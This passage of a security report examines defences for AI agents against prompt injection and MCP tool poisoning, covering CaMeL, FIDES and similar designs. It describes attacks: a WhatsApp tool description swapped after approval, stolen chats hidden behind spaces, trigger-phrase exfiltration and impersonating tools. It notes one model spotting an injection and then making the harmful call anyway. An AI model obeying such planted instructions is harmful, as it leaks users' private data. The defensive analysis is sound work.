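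Before a tool result enters the context, FIDES compares the result's labels with the context's. If the result is less trusted than the context, or fewer people may read it, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context's labels don't change. The model can then ask the tool-less model a question about the stored text, and the answer goes into another variable with the same labels as that text. The model can also read the variable itself, but then the context takes on the stricter labels for the rest of the task.

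FIDES has two basic rules for calls, which an organisation can combine differently for each tool:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the context that produced it and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data *a* to a set of recipients R may run only if R ⊆ readers(*a*), meaning that every recipient may read the data.

### One email through both designs

Suppose Ana, a patient at the clinic, emails to ask when her next appointment is and gives her patient number. A receptionist tells the agent to answer the newest email with the sender's next appointment. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the clinic can trust the address but not the text of the email.

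CaMeL's privileged model might write this program:

```
email  = read_newest_email()
number = ask_toolless_model(email.text, "patient number", integer)
record = look_up(number)
send_email(to = email.sender, body = record.next_appointment)
```

FIDES would make the same four calls one at a time, and the privileged model would receive variable names instead of the values. The labels below follow FIDES's rules, and CaMeL's records would contain much the same information.

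| Value | Where it comes from | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | Mail server | yes | Clinic and sender |
| Text of the email | Sender | no | Clinic and sender |
| Patient number | Sender, through the tool-less model | no | Clinic and sender |
| Next appointment | Clinic records, selected by the sender's number | no | Clinic, plus the patient if she is the sender |

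The last row shows how labels combine. The records are trusted, but this one was selected using an untrusted number, so the result is untrusted too. The clinic and the patient may read the record, and the clinic and the sender may read the email, so only people in both groups may read the appointment.

The clinic can let the lookup run because it changes nothing and its result stays labelled. The policy for outgoing email must require a trusted recipient and apply the rule on readers, but it can allow an untrusted body. Ana's reply meets both conditions. In the earlier version of the clinic, reading a stranger's message barred the agent from the records and from email, so staff had to build two special crossings. Here, the privileged model has read only the receptionist's request, so its context is still public and trusted when it sends the reply.

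| If the email contains | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| A planted order to send the patient list to an outside address | The program has no such step | The privileged model never sees the order, and the tool-less model can return only a number |
| Ana's patient number, sent from somebody else's account | The policy blocks the reply, because the sender may not read Ana's record | The rule on readers blocks the reply, if the clinic enforces it |
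| A request to cancel the appointment | The sender receives the appointment time, and nobody cancels it | The same, unless the privileged model first finds out what the email asks for |

The "if" in the second row matters because Costa and colleagues tested looser policies. An email could go out if it met either rule, and for the first rule they checked whether the context was trusted but ignored the arguments. The reasoning is that the user intended any disclosure decided on in a trusted context. That reasoning fails when a stranger's email contains Ana's number. The receptionist did want the agent to reply to the sender, and the context is trusted, but the stranger would receive Ana's appointment time.

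In the same tests, whether an agent could make a payment depended only on whether its context was trusted. An agent that passed along the account number from the altered invoice as a variable could therefore have paid the attacker. The full rules close both gaps, but they also block more legitimate work, which the published scores for FIDES do not reflect.

### The 2025 results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a bank account and the workplace chat service Slack. The figures below show the percentage of tasks the agent completed without an attack. They are from 2025 and use OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are now several generations old. The "one context label" agent has no variables, so everything it reads affects its context.

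| Setting | No defence, GPT-4o | One context label, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 60.8 |

FIDES helped most where reading one untrusted item would otherwise have blocked nearly everything that followed. It did worse in travel with GPT-4o, partly because many travel tools needed only the rule on readers, which the simpler agent could satisfy without variables. GPT-4o also often mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls, mistakes that were less common with o1. The gap between an undefended agent and FIDES was about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1, which suggests that part of the gap came from the model's difficulty with an unfamiliar way of working.

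Costa and colleagues planted instructions written by someone who knew the agent's tools. The attacks succeeded 152 times against the undefended agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies off, and never with them on. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes with the policies on. Costa and colleagues rejected those after reading the transcripts, because the benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent attempts a call that the policy then blocks. They also excluded attacks that only change the agent's wording, such as an instruction to praise a particular hotel.

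CaMeL's 2025 evaluation recorded two successful injections. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) attributes one to a task that told the agent to pay whatever a document asked for, and the other to a quoted hotel review that happened to match the text the benchmark checked for. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that policy checks in such designs cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

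### Newer models and a successor to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times, and compared it with their own agent, Randori, whose checks are always on. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. The totals in the last column differ because some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish.

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
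|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Even with its policies off, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, because it writes its program before reading anything untrusted. Garby and colleagues looked at all 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attacker needs a call that a program for the user's task would never contain. A program that summarizes recent payments, for example, has no payment step to exploit. In the other 47, the program makes the kind of call the attacker wants, so the policies can add protection.

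On these tasks, the policies stopped the remaining 1% or fewer of attacks but reduced completed work by nearly half. That could still be worthwhile for a bank, where one wrong transfer may do more harm than many refused tasks. AgentDojo also spreads its attacks evenly over the 144 pairings, whereas a real attacker would concentrate on the 47.

Two attacks that succeeded against CaMeL without policies show that the privileged model's program can undo the separation. The task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that would run whichever tool the file named, which gave whoever wrote the file the control that the design was supposed to remove.

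Randori's scores come from one setting with 16 tasks, so they are limited evidence that it avoids the trade-off. The 95% interval around its 75% score runs from about 56% to 94% and overlaps with the interval for CaMeL with policies on. How Randori recovers the lost tasks is more informative than the size of the gain, and it depends on an exception that the next objection makes necessary.

### When the email decides the next step

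A receptionist who asks the agent to "deal with the newest email" has not specified any steps. The email might ask for an appointment time, a cancellation or a copy of a bill, so someone or something has to read it before choosing a tool.

Costa and colleagues define the difference exactly. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task *t* when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be:

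⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

By one count, the right plan depends on data the agent reads along the way in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, against 43.8% in banking and 42.9% in Slack. CaMeL's banking results therefore come from one of the settings that suit it least. A CaMeL program can branch on a value, but the privileged model has to write the branches in advance, because it cannot read an email and then revise its plan.

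FIDES partly solves this by letting the privileged model ask the tool-less model a question with a fixed set of possible replies, and then read the reply. In one example from the paper, the user asks the agent to check a Paris hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. The tool-less model reads the reviews and returns "true", and the privileged model makes the booking. Someone who planted text in the reviews could get the room booked when it should not be, but could not change the hotel or the dates.

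A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. FIDES can therefore label a reply with its type as well as its origin, so an organisation can let an untrusted "true" influence a payment while refusing an untrusted sentence. The bits add up over many questions, so the clinic would also want to limit how many the agent can ask. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at a finished run cannot tell a harmless release of this kind from a leak. Costa and colleagues left fixed reply formats out of the agent they tested, so their results are not evidence for or against these formats.

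Another reply is to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues, largely the same Microsoft team, built the agent PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. The user can endorse a piece of untrusted data, and FIDES then treats it as trusted. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, whereas an agent that read it without endorsement would need approval for each of the ten calls. The user must read the email carefully, because endorsing a malicious one approves everything in it.

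Randori lets the privileged model write endorsements into its program before it has seen any outside data. For example, if asked to pay a bill saved in a file, it can mark the file's contents as trusted for that payment. Removing this ability cut the number of tasks completed with the model Qwen3.7-plus from 36 of 48 to 30. Both successful attacks on Randori relied on an endorsement. The user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues regard this as the limit of what information flow control can do, because the labels cannot show that a bill is fraudulent when the user has asked the agent to trust it. The clinic could still add a control outside the labels, such as a list of known payees.

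Zhou and colleagues drop the split entirely. Their agent reads each result before writing the next piece of its program, and a type checker, which tests code against declared rules before it runs, rejects any piece that breaks the policy. This suits tasks whose later steps depend on earlier results, but a hijacked model can now write code, so security depends entirely on the rules. Enforcing a policy also still reduces the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues report that on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Zhou's system completed 15 of 21 without an information flow policy and 8 with one, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Many of those tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow, and Zhou and colleagues also suggest asking the user.

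### Labels that only get stricter

Combining data can remove readers and trust from a label but never restore them, so an agent on a long task tends to end up being allowed to do very little. With one context label, the completion rate on Slack fell from 93.3% to 20.0% (see the table above) because a single channel message was enough to make the context untrusted.

Variables only delay the problem, because a value computed from an untrusted variable is still untrusted. In Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, the privileged model writes a whole plan, which SPA checks before any tool runs. About 81% of runs used a tool with the label checks off, and 37% did with them on. The checks rejected about 53% of runs outright. They also stopped the attacks that had succeeded without them, which were four in total (0.4% of attempts), all on a banking task.

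SPA also keeps labels on data that the agent saves for later, so the account number on Monday's altered invoice is still untrusted on Tuesday. On a version of AgentDojo split into several requests, SPA completed 62.5% of tasks without label checks and 35.3% with them. Girrens and Wang think this drop is inherent in strict integrity rules.

Making the permission narrower than the whole call can recover some of it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs software after reading an error log that an attacker could have written. The log may identify the file that failed, so trusted code checks that the path is valid and releases it only for the repair tool's "file" field. The log cannot fill the "approved" field, choose a different tool or trigger a second attempt. In 400 coding runs, the agent completed 231 tasks safely,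 and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. In the clinic, an equivalent rule would let a patient number from an email select a record but not a recipient. Somebody has to write a check for each such field, which is the same kind of work as writing CaMeL's policies.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark comparison is unfair to these systems because it leaves out the approvals that an agent without labels would need in practice. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before any consequential action. To count these approvals, Kolluri and colleagues propose TCR@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* calls that break the policy. The published FIDES figures correspond to TCR@0, which allows no approvals, while the undefended agents had in effect unlimited approvals.

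By that measure, even a basic label system cut approvals on AgentDojo by up to a factor of 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. PRUDENTIA cut them by up to a factor of 1.9 compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals. The gain comes from telling the privileged model what the labels and policies are, so that it can put off opening an untrusted variable until it has made the calls that need a trusted context. The argument is good for an office assistant with a user at the keyboard, but it doesn't help GitHub's automatic workflows, which often run with nobody there to ask.

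Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report a much smaller drop in completed tasks, at most three percentage points on eight benchmarks. Their system examines each tool call just before it runs, comparing its effects with what the user's request authorises. But the version they tested can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked. Their proof covers a stricter version that cannot do this, so the formal guarantee does not apply to the version with the small drop.

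### Secrets that show in what the agent does

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose the clinic's agent checks a test result and orders a treatment kit from an outside supplier only if the result is positive. The order contains only the clinic's address, but the supplier still learns that a patient tested positive.

FIDES's guarantee excludes this kind of leak. It promises what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect of one particular sequence of calls, and let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the data that differ only in their secrets. Then:

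if d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

The secrets therefore cannot affect what the outsider sees as long as the sequence of calls stays the same. The definition does not cover an outsider who can observe which sequence the agent chose. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it because it would in effect forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. They point out that developers of web browsers and other software have long accepted the same compromise.

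CaMeL tries to cover these leaks as well. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is high, the interpreter treats the email as dependent on the balance and blocks it. Garby and colleagues found ways around this. For example, a program can set a public marker to "high" and then change it to "low" if the balance is small. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when a secret-dependent step changes it. When the balance is large, the program skips that step, so the marker stays public even though its value reveals that the balance is large.

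Retries cause a wider leak. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a loop that restarts the program after a failure and does not track information flow. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts reveal all of it. CaMeL also treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text. These are faults in one implementation, but they were hard to find. Garby and colleagues responded by writing Randori's interpreter in the proof language Lean, with a machine-checked proof that labels track every information flow in the interpreter. Randori tests programs in a practice environment with invented data and uses the real tools only once it has a working program. Randori's guarantee does not cover what an outsider can infer from whether a program finishes.

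SPA takes the strict approach to branches. If a step runs only when condition *p* holds, the step inherits the labels of the data in *p*, whatever the step contains. The order for the treatment kit would therefore count as patient data, and SPA would reject the plan before the agent looked at any result. This prevents the leak but also stops the clinic from ordering the kit. The clinic could avoid the conflict by ordering kits in bulk, so that no single order depends on a patient.

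Agents have leaked data this way in tests. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who shares a page that mixes genuine private records with invented ones and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to touch the genuine entries in order to protect the owner's privacy, which shows the attacker which ones they are. This attack and two related ones extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items from an agent whose only defence was carefully written instructions. None of the three attacks uses prompt injection.

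Their defence, FlowSeal, labels each sensitive record with its owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares anything. When a call might disclose a protected record, a separate model compares the proposed output with the record, without seeing the attacker's side of the conversation. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% in their tests, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best competing defence. With live Gmail and Notion accounts connected through MCP, the clean-up attack extracted 34.7% of items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. The separate model can misjudge, so FlowSeal gives up some certainty to catch leaks that simple labels miss. It also leaves prompt injection to other defences, so it would complement CaMeL or FIDES rather than replace them.

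### Trusting the tools

These designs check what goes into a tool and label what comes out. CaMeL, FIDES and several of their successors assume that the tool does what its description claims. If the clinic's appointment tool contains code that copies each record to an outside server, the copying happens inside the tool, where labels on the call cannot prevent it. Costa and colleagues state this assumption, as do Kolluri, Santos-Grueiro and Shim. Girrens and Wang instead assume that some tools may be malicious, and their system, SPA, can run a tool in a container with no network access. That would stop the copying, but a tool that has to fetch its records over a network would not work there.

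Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that trusting the tools no longer fits how people use agents, because many install add-ons written by strangers. They cite an audit that found at least one security flaw in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. In their comparison of defences, CaMeL gets full marks for keeping planted instructions and misdirected data out of tool calls, but none for restraining the tools themselves. The usual reply is that other controls, such as a sandbox or a review before installation, should restrain the tools. That is fair if the organisation has those controls.

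Qu and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even when no tool is malicious. An agent that reviews papers or compares products has to form an opinion from outside text. They would require that J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J is the agent's decision on request *q* and data *d*, and δ is added text that should make no difference, such as a sentence in a paper claiming that the paper is important. CaMeL cannot ensure this, because the added text can change the tool-less model's answer without changing any tool call. The labels record that the answer came from an untrusted source, so a clinic could refuse to act on such opinions until a person has reviewed them.

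MCP makes the assumption about tools harder to defend, because the privileged model must never read untrusted text but does read tool descriptions, which an outside company may have written. Costa and colleagues treat these descriptions as trusted. Girrens and Wang tried hiding them from the privileged model. In SPA's optional "abstract" mode, a model works out from the user's request which tools the task should need, the privileged model plans with those imagined tools, and software then looks for installed tools that match. About three-quarters of runs failed at the matching step, and the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 14.1% even without label checks. Until matching improves, an organisation that uses outside servers has to let the privileged model read their tool descriptions, so it needs a way to know who wrote them and whether they have changed.

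## A WhatsApp tool whose description changed after approval

In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that stole a user's WhatsApp messages through an agent that never called the attacker's tool. The agent only had to read the tool's description.

### One greeting, sent to the wrong number

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the agent ran in Cursor and was connected to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered one tool, which returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was accurate when the user installed it, but the researchers had programmed the server to switch to another description the second time it started.

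The new description contained instructions for using the WhatsApp server's sending tool. The model was to replace the recipient of any message with the attacker's number and add the chats it had already read to the message. The attacker falsely presented these changes as a technical requirement for delivery.

| Step | What the user sees | What enters the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| First start of the attacker's server | A harmless tool, which the user approves | The harmless description |
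| Second start | Nothing new | The instructions about WhatsApp |
| The user asks about recent chats | An ordinary request to read them | The chat history |
| The user asks to send a short greeting | A request to send a message | Nothing more is needed |

Cursor asked the user to confirm the last call, but it showed the recipient as a bare phone number, which is hard to check for someone who relies on a contact list. The message seemed to contain only the greeting because a long run of spaces had pushed the stolen chats out of view to the right. Almost a year later, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that users of Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding agent, still had to scroll sideways to read long values in full.

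Invariant Labs points out that an attacker's server could also show the harmful description for only a few hours, or only to certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

### Why checking calls comes too late

Tool descriptions enter the model's context when the client lists the tools, so the attacker's instructions are there before any call can be reviewed. The model then proposes a call to a tool the user trusts. A gateway that checked calls would have received only ordinary requests to the WhatsApp server. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, since the server only supplied text. An outgoing address filter would have allowed the message because it was sent through WhatsApp.

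Labels help only if they cover tool descriptions. If the clinic counted an outside company's tool description as outside data, connecting the weather server would make the whole context untrusted, and the agent could not open any records, even before its first tool call. FIDES avoids this by treating descriptions as trusted, so it would have accepted the attacker's number as the model's own choice. Its separate rule on who may read data would still have blocked the message, if the organisation enforced it, because the attacker had no right to read the chats.

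The NSA's first rule, grouping tools by data class, offers a simpler remedy. An organisation that followed it would give the fact-of-the-day tool and the chat tool to different agents, because facts of the day are public and chat histories are private. The attacker's description would then never reach the model that handles the chats, however often it changed.

### Three problems that often occur together

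The WhatsApp attack combined a poisoned description, one server's influence over another server's tool, and a change after approval. An organisation can face any of these alone, and the remedies differ. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published six days before the WhatsApp demonstration, calls the three problems tool poisoning, shadowing and the "rug pull".

| Problem | Example | What addresses it |
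|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | A tool for adding numbers has a description that makes the model read the user's passwords and keys and pass them along in an extra field | Reading or scanning the description before approving it |
| Shadowing | The description of an adding tool makes the model send every email to the attacker, using a trusted email server | Keeping the two servers out of the same context |
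| Change after approval | A server replaces a description that the user has already accepted | Comparing each new listing with the approved one |

A poisoned description can work without involving another server. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The attacker could instead choose a trigger that appears only in valuable conversations, such as the pattern of an access key.

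A change after approval can expose sensitive data even without a planted instruction. Suppose the company behind the clinic's weather tool adds a "reason for trip" field to give better travel advice. The model might fill it with a patient's appointment details.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) catalogues 38 threats to MCP systems and groups them by the kind of remedy they need. Poisoned descriptions need checks on the text, while changes after approval need cryptographic controls such as signed tool lists. The paper puts overly ready approval by users in another group, for which it recommends software-enforced rules.

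### How often models obey a poisoned description

The first large test, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), used models that are now old. The researchers took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and added one poisoned tool at a time to the list an agent saw. The current version has 1,348 cases, though other papers cite an earlier count of 1,312. The 20 agents included four Qwen models, each tested twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. An attack succeeded if the agent chose a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's instruction.

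Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type, at 46.7%, changed one value in a call the user had asked for, as the WhatsApp attack did. Attacks that tried to make the agent take an unrelated action succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. The agents rarely recognised an attack, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Reasoning made the agents more vulnerable, raising the attack success rate for the smallest Qwen model from 14.0% to 41.8%. The researchers attribute this to better instruction-following.

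The wording of a tool description matters because the description is in the context from the start but has to take effect later. When Wang and colleagues moved planted instructions from an older benchmark for tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate fell to almost zero. They think the instructions failed for not specifying when to act. The WhatsApp description specified when to act and gave the model a reason.

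Invariant Labs also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions for the agent. This leaked the user's contacts but was somewhat harder to do. The researchers suspected that models give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the newest comparable test in July 2026 and reported it in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They tested each of 18 models against 45 attacks in each of 12 configurations. Eleven configurations used agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and the twelfth called the model directly. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 runs that produced a result.

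| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The best models have improved a lot. Opus 4.8 refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. But in four of the ten runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the prompt injection in its reply and then made the harmful call anyway.

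A low rate can also overstate a model's safety. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in the 2026 test. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completes the ordinary task, so a model that rarely calls tools would look safe. They also used known attack techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data. An attacker who tailors the text to one model could succeed more often.

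*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested tools that web pages offer to agents, suggests that better models help least against attacks that rely on the mere presence of a malicious tool. Those attacks succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on average, while attacks that relied on the wording of a description succeeded 0% to 78% of the time, depending on the attack and on which of three recent models it targeted.

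Two studies disagree about how much the software around the model matters, but they looked at different layers of it. Shaikh and Montaruli tested frameworks, which mostly pass text along. They found that nine of their 12 configurations had similar rates, between 23% and 26%, and that none deliberately checked descriptions. Huang and colleagues tested finished applications, which add their own standing instructions and approval boxes. They gave the same model to six applications, saw different outcomes, and concluded that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Even so, five of the seven applications they tested did not check descriptions before handing them to the model.

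### Pinning a tool by its hash

A client can detect a changed description without understanding it. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a different one. To pin a tool, the client stores a hash of its name, description and input schema when the user approves it, and compares hashes whenever the server lists its tools again:

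```
for each tool in the server's new list:
    h = hash(name, description, input schema)
    if h == the hash stored for this server and tool:
        offer the tool to the model
    else:
        keep the tool out of the context
        show the user the old and new versions and ask
```

The comparison has to happen before the text enters the context, because a warning that appears alongside a poisoned description comes too late. A tool with no stored hash prompts the same question, so a server cannot avoid the check by adding a new tool.

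Suppose the clinic approved a weather tool that takes a town and a date as inputs and has the description "Returns the forecast for a town". Each row below compares a possible later version with the approved one, using invented four-character hashes.

| Later version | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 7c1e | The agent can use the tool |
| The description adds that temperatures are in Celsius | b904 | The client asks, and the clinic approves |
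| A new input asks for the reason for the trip | 22fa | The client asks, and the clinic refuses |
| The description adds instructions about the email tool | e51d | The client asks, and the clinic disconnects the server |
| The company starts selling the queries it receives | 7c1e | The agent can use the tool |

The hash should cover everything the server writes that the model can read, including the input descriptions in the schema and the annotations, which are the server's notes on how a tool behaves. In the 2026 test, instructions hidden in annotations succeeded 24.3% of the time. The client also needs to put the fields in a fixed order before hashing, so that merely reordering them does not trigger a question to the user.

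Pinning takes little computing time. All the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined request the tool list at most once per session, but none compares it with the previous list. In the July 2026 edition of MCP, a server sends a time limit for reusing its list, which is five minutes in Model Context Protocol's example. A client that fetches the list again when the limit expires should also repeat the comparison.

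Shaikh and Montaruli reported the missing protection to the maintainers of MCP's official software library, who rejected the report. The maintainers replied that the protection against such changes is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about notifications, because the server sends the notice that its tool list has changed, and a malicious server can leave it out. But a client can detect changes without the notice by comparing hashes. Reviewing calls is a weak substitute, because the WhatsApp user had the chance to review the call.

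Tools for pinning already exist outside the protocol. Invariant Labs released a scanner that looks for poisoned and changed descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*). According to Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026), Microsoft recommends that organisations with remote servers keep a registry of pinned tool definitions and flag any deviation from them.

### What a matching hash cannot show

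A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed, so if a tool was malicious when the user approved it, pinning preserves the malicious version. Someone has to read the description before approving it, and software can help with only part of that. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks, but missed those that were worded as company policy, were written in another language, used invisible characters, or put the instructions outside the description. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason. At that rate, a clinic with 50 harmless tools would get about four false alarms.

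As the last row of the clinic's table shows, a server's code can change while the tool's description stays the same. A weather server could start storing the towns it receives or returning forecasts with planted instructions, and every hash would still match. The clinic needs other controls, such as limiting the data the tool may receive and labelling its results as untrusted. Pinning also doesn't protect against a new tool that copies a trusted tool's name, or code that has a valid signature but leaks data.

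Huang and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who see frequent requests approve them without reading. Pinning should help because it produces far fewer requests than approving every call, but most changes will be harmless and users will learn to expect that. If an organisation used 50 outside tools and each changed once a quarter, there would be 200 changes a year, and 20 employees with their own clients would answer 4,000 requests between them. With a central registry, one reviewer could answer each request once and see exactly which words had changed, while the employees' clients withheld the tool.

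### Local servers and remote ones

If the server runs on the organisation's own machines, the organisation can pin the exact version of the code, record a hash of the whole package and refuse to start anything else. With a remote server, it can pin only the text the server sends, and the server's operator can change the code behind that text at any time.

Luca Beurer-Kellner, who carried out the WhatsApp demonstration with Marc Fischer, made a similar comparison in a Hacker News discussion of *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*. He wrote that the package manager, which installs the software, should vet local servers, and that remote servers are harder to verify.

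Pinning only the code would probably not have stopped his own attack. The server changed its description on its second start without an update, so its code most likely contained both descriptions from the beginning, and the package's hash would have been the same on both days. Comparing hashes of the description would have revealed the change. Reading the code carefully would have revealed it before installation. The NSA recommends that organisations with a code-auditing process apply the strictest version of it to MCP servers.

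A remote server can hide a change more easily because it may tailor its tool list to the access token. A malicious operator could send a poisoned description to one customer and a clean one to everyone else, including the reviewers. A registry therefore protects employees only if the gateway or each client checks the tool list it receives against the registered hash.

| | Local server | Remote server |
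|---|---|---|
| What the organisation can pin | The code and the tool list | The tool list |
| Who can change what the tool does | Whoever installs updates, unless the code downloads new instructions itself | The operator, at any time |
| Who sees the data in each call | The organisation, if it blocks outgoing traffic | The operator |
| What a malicious server can reach | Anything on the machine that a sandbox does not block | Whatever the agent sends it |

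These differences support the NSA's preference for local servers when data is private, but only if the organisation isolates those servers from one another. *CVE-2026-46555*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server, which may not be the one in the demonstration. The server's local interface had no login, so any program running under the same user account, including the user's other MCP servers, could send WhatsApp messages and attach the user's private files. An attacker who controlled one of those other servers could have done this without misleading the model.

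OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) dates the flaw to July and rates its severity 7.7 out of 10. The flaw affects versions before 0.2.1, and a clinic that had pinned one of those versions would have kept it until someone approved the update.

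## Tools that impersonate other tools, and how origin can be checked

Pinning catches a tool that changes after approval, but an attacker can leave the approved tool alone and offer a copy of it from another server. Suppose the clinic's agent looks up patients with a tool called `find_patient`. The clinic then connects an outside scheduling server, which also offers a `find_patient` with the same description. If the model picks the copy, the attacker learns the patient's name and can return a false record. A scanner would find no planted instructions in the copied description, and the description's hash would stay the same.

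### One honest tool and one hostile copy

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often models choose the wrong tool in this situation. They connected a client to an honest server and a hostile one. The honest server's only tool, `data_fetch_and_store`, takes a dataset and a destination and stores the dataset there. The hostile server also offered one tool, which the researchers varied in three ways:

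- The name was either the honest tool's name or one unrelated to the task.
- The description was a copy, a description of some other task, or a version of the original with added claims of authority, such as official verification.
- The input schema accepted either the inputs the task needs or unrelated ones.

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. For each one, every model received ten wordings of the same request, five times each, for 50 trials per model and combination and 3,000 in all. Half the wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

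The table shows how often each model chose the hostile tool and, in brackets, how often it asked the user instead. In the remaining trials it chose the honest tool.

| What the hostile tool copied | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description and schema | 100% | 6% (94%) | 84% (16%) | 100% | 100% |
| Name and schema, plus claims of authority | 96% | 26% (74%) | 70% (30%) | 100% | 100% |
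| Name and schema | 12% | 0% (22%) | 60% (22%) | 40% | 28% |
| Name, plus claims of authority | 4% | 0% (24%) | 2% (52%) | 18% | 56% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% (22%) | 0% (46%) | 0% | 0% |
| Name only | 2% | 0% (2%) | 0% (20%) | 0% | 0% |
| Schema, plus claims of authority | 4% | 0% (22%) | 42% (56%) | 20% | 50% |
| Description and schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |

In the other four combinations, every model chose the honest tool every time.

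A hostile tool that copied only the honest tool's name misled GPT-5.4 once in 50 trials and never misled the other models. The input schema made the biggest difference. When the hostile tool copied the honest tool's name and description but asked for unrelated inputs, no model chose it. When it also accepted the right inputs, the five models chose it 78% of the time on average.

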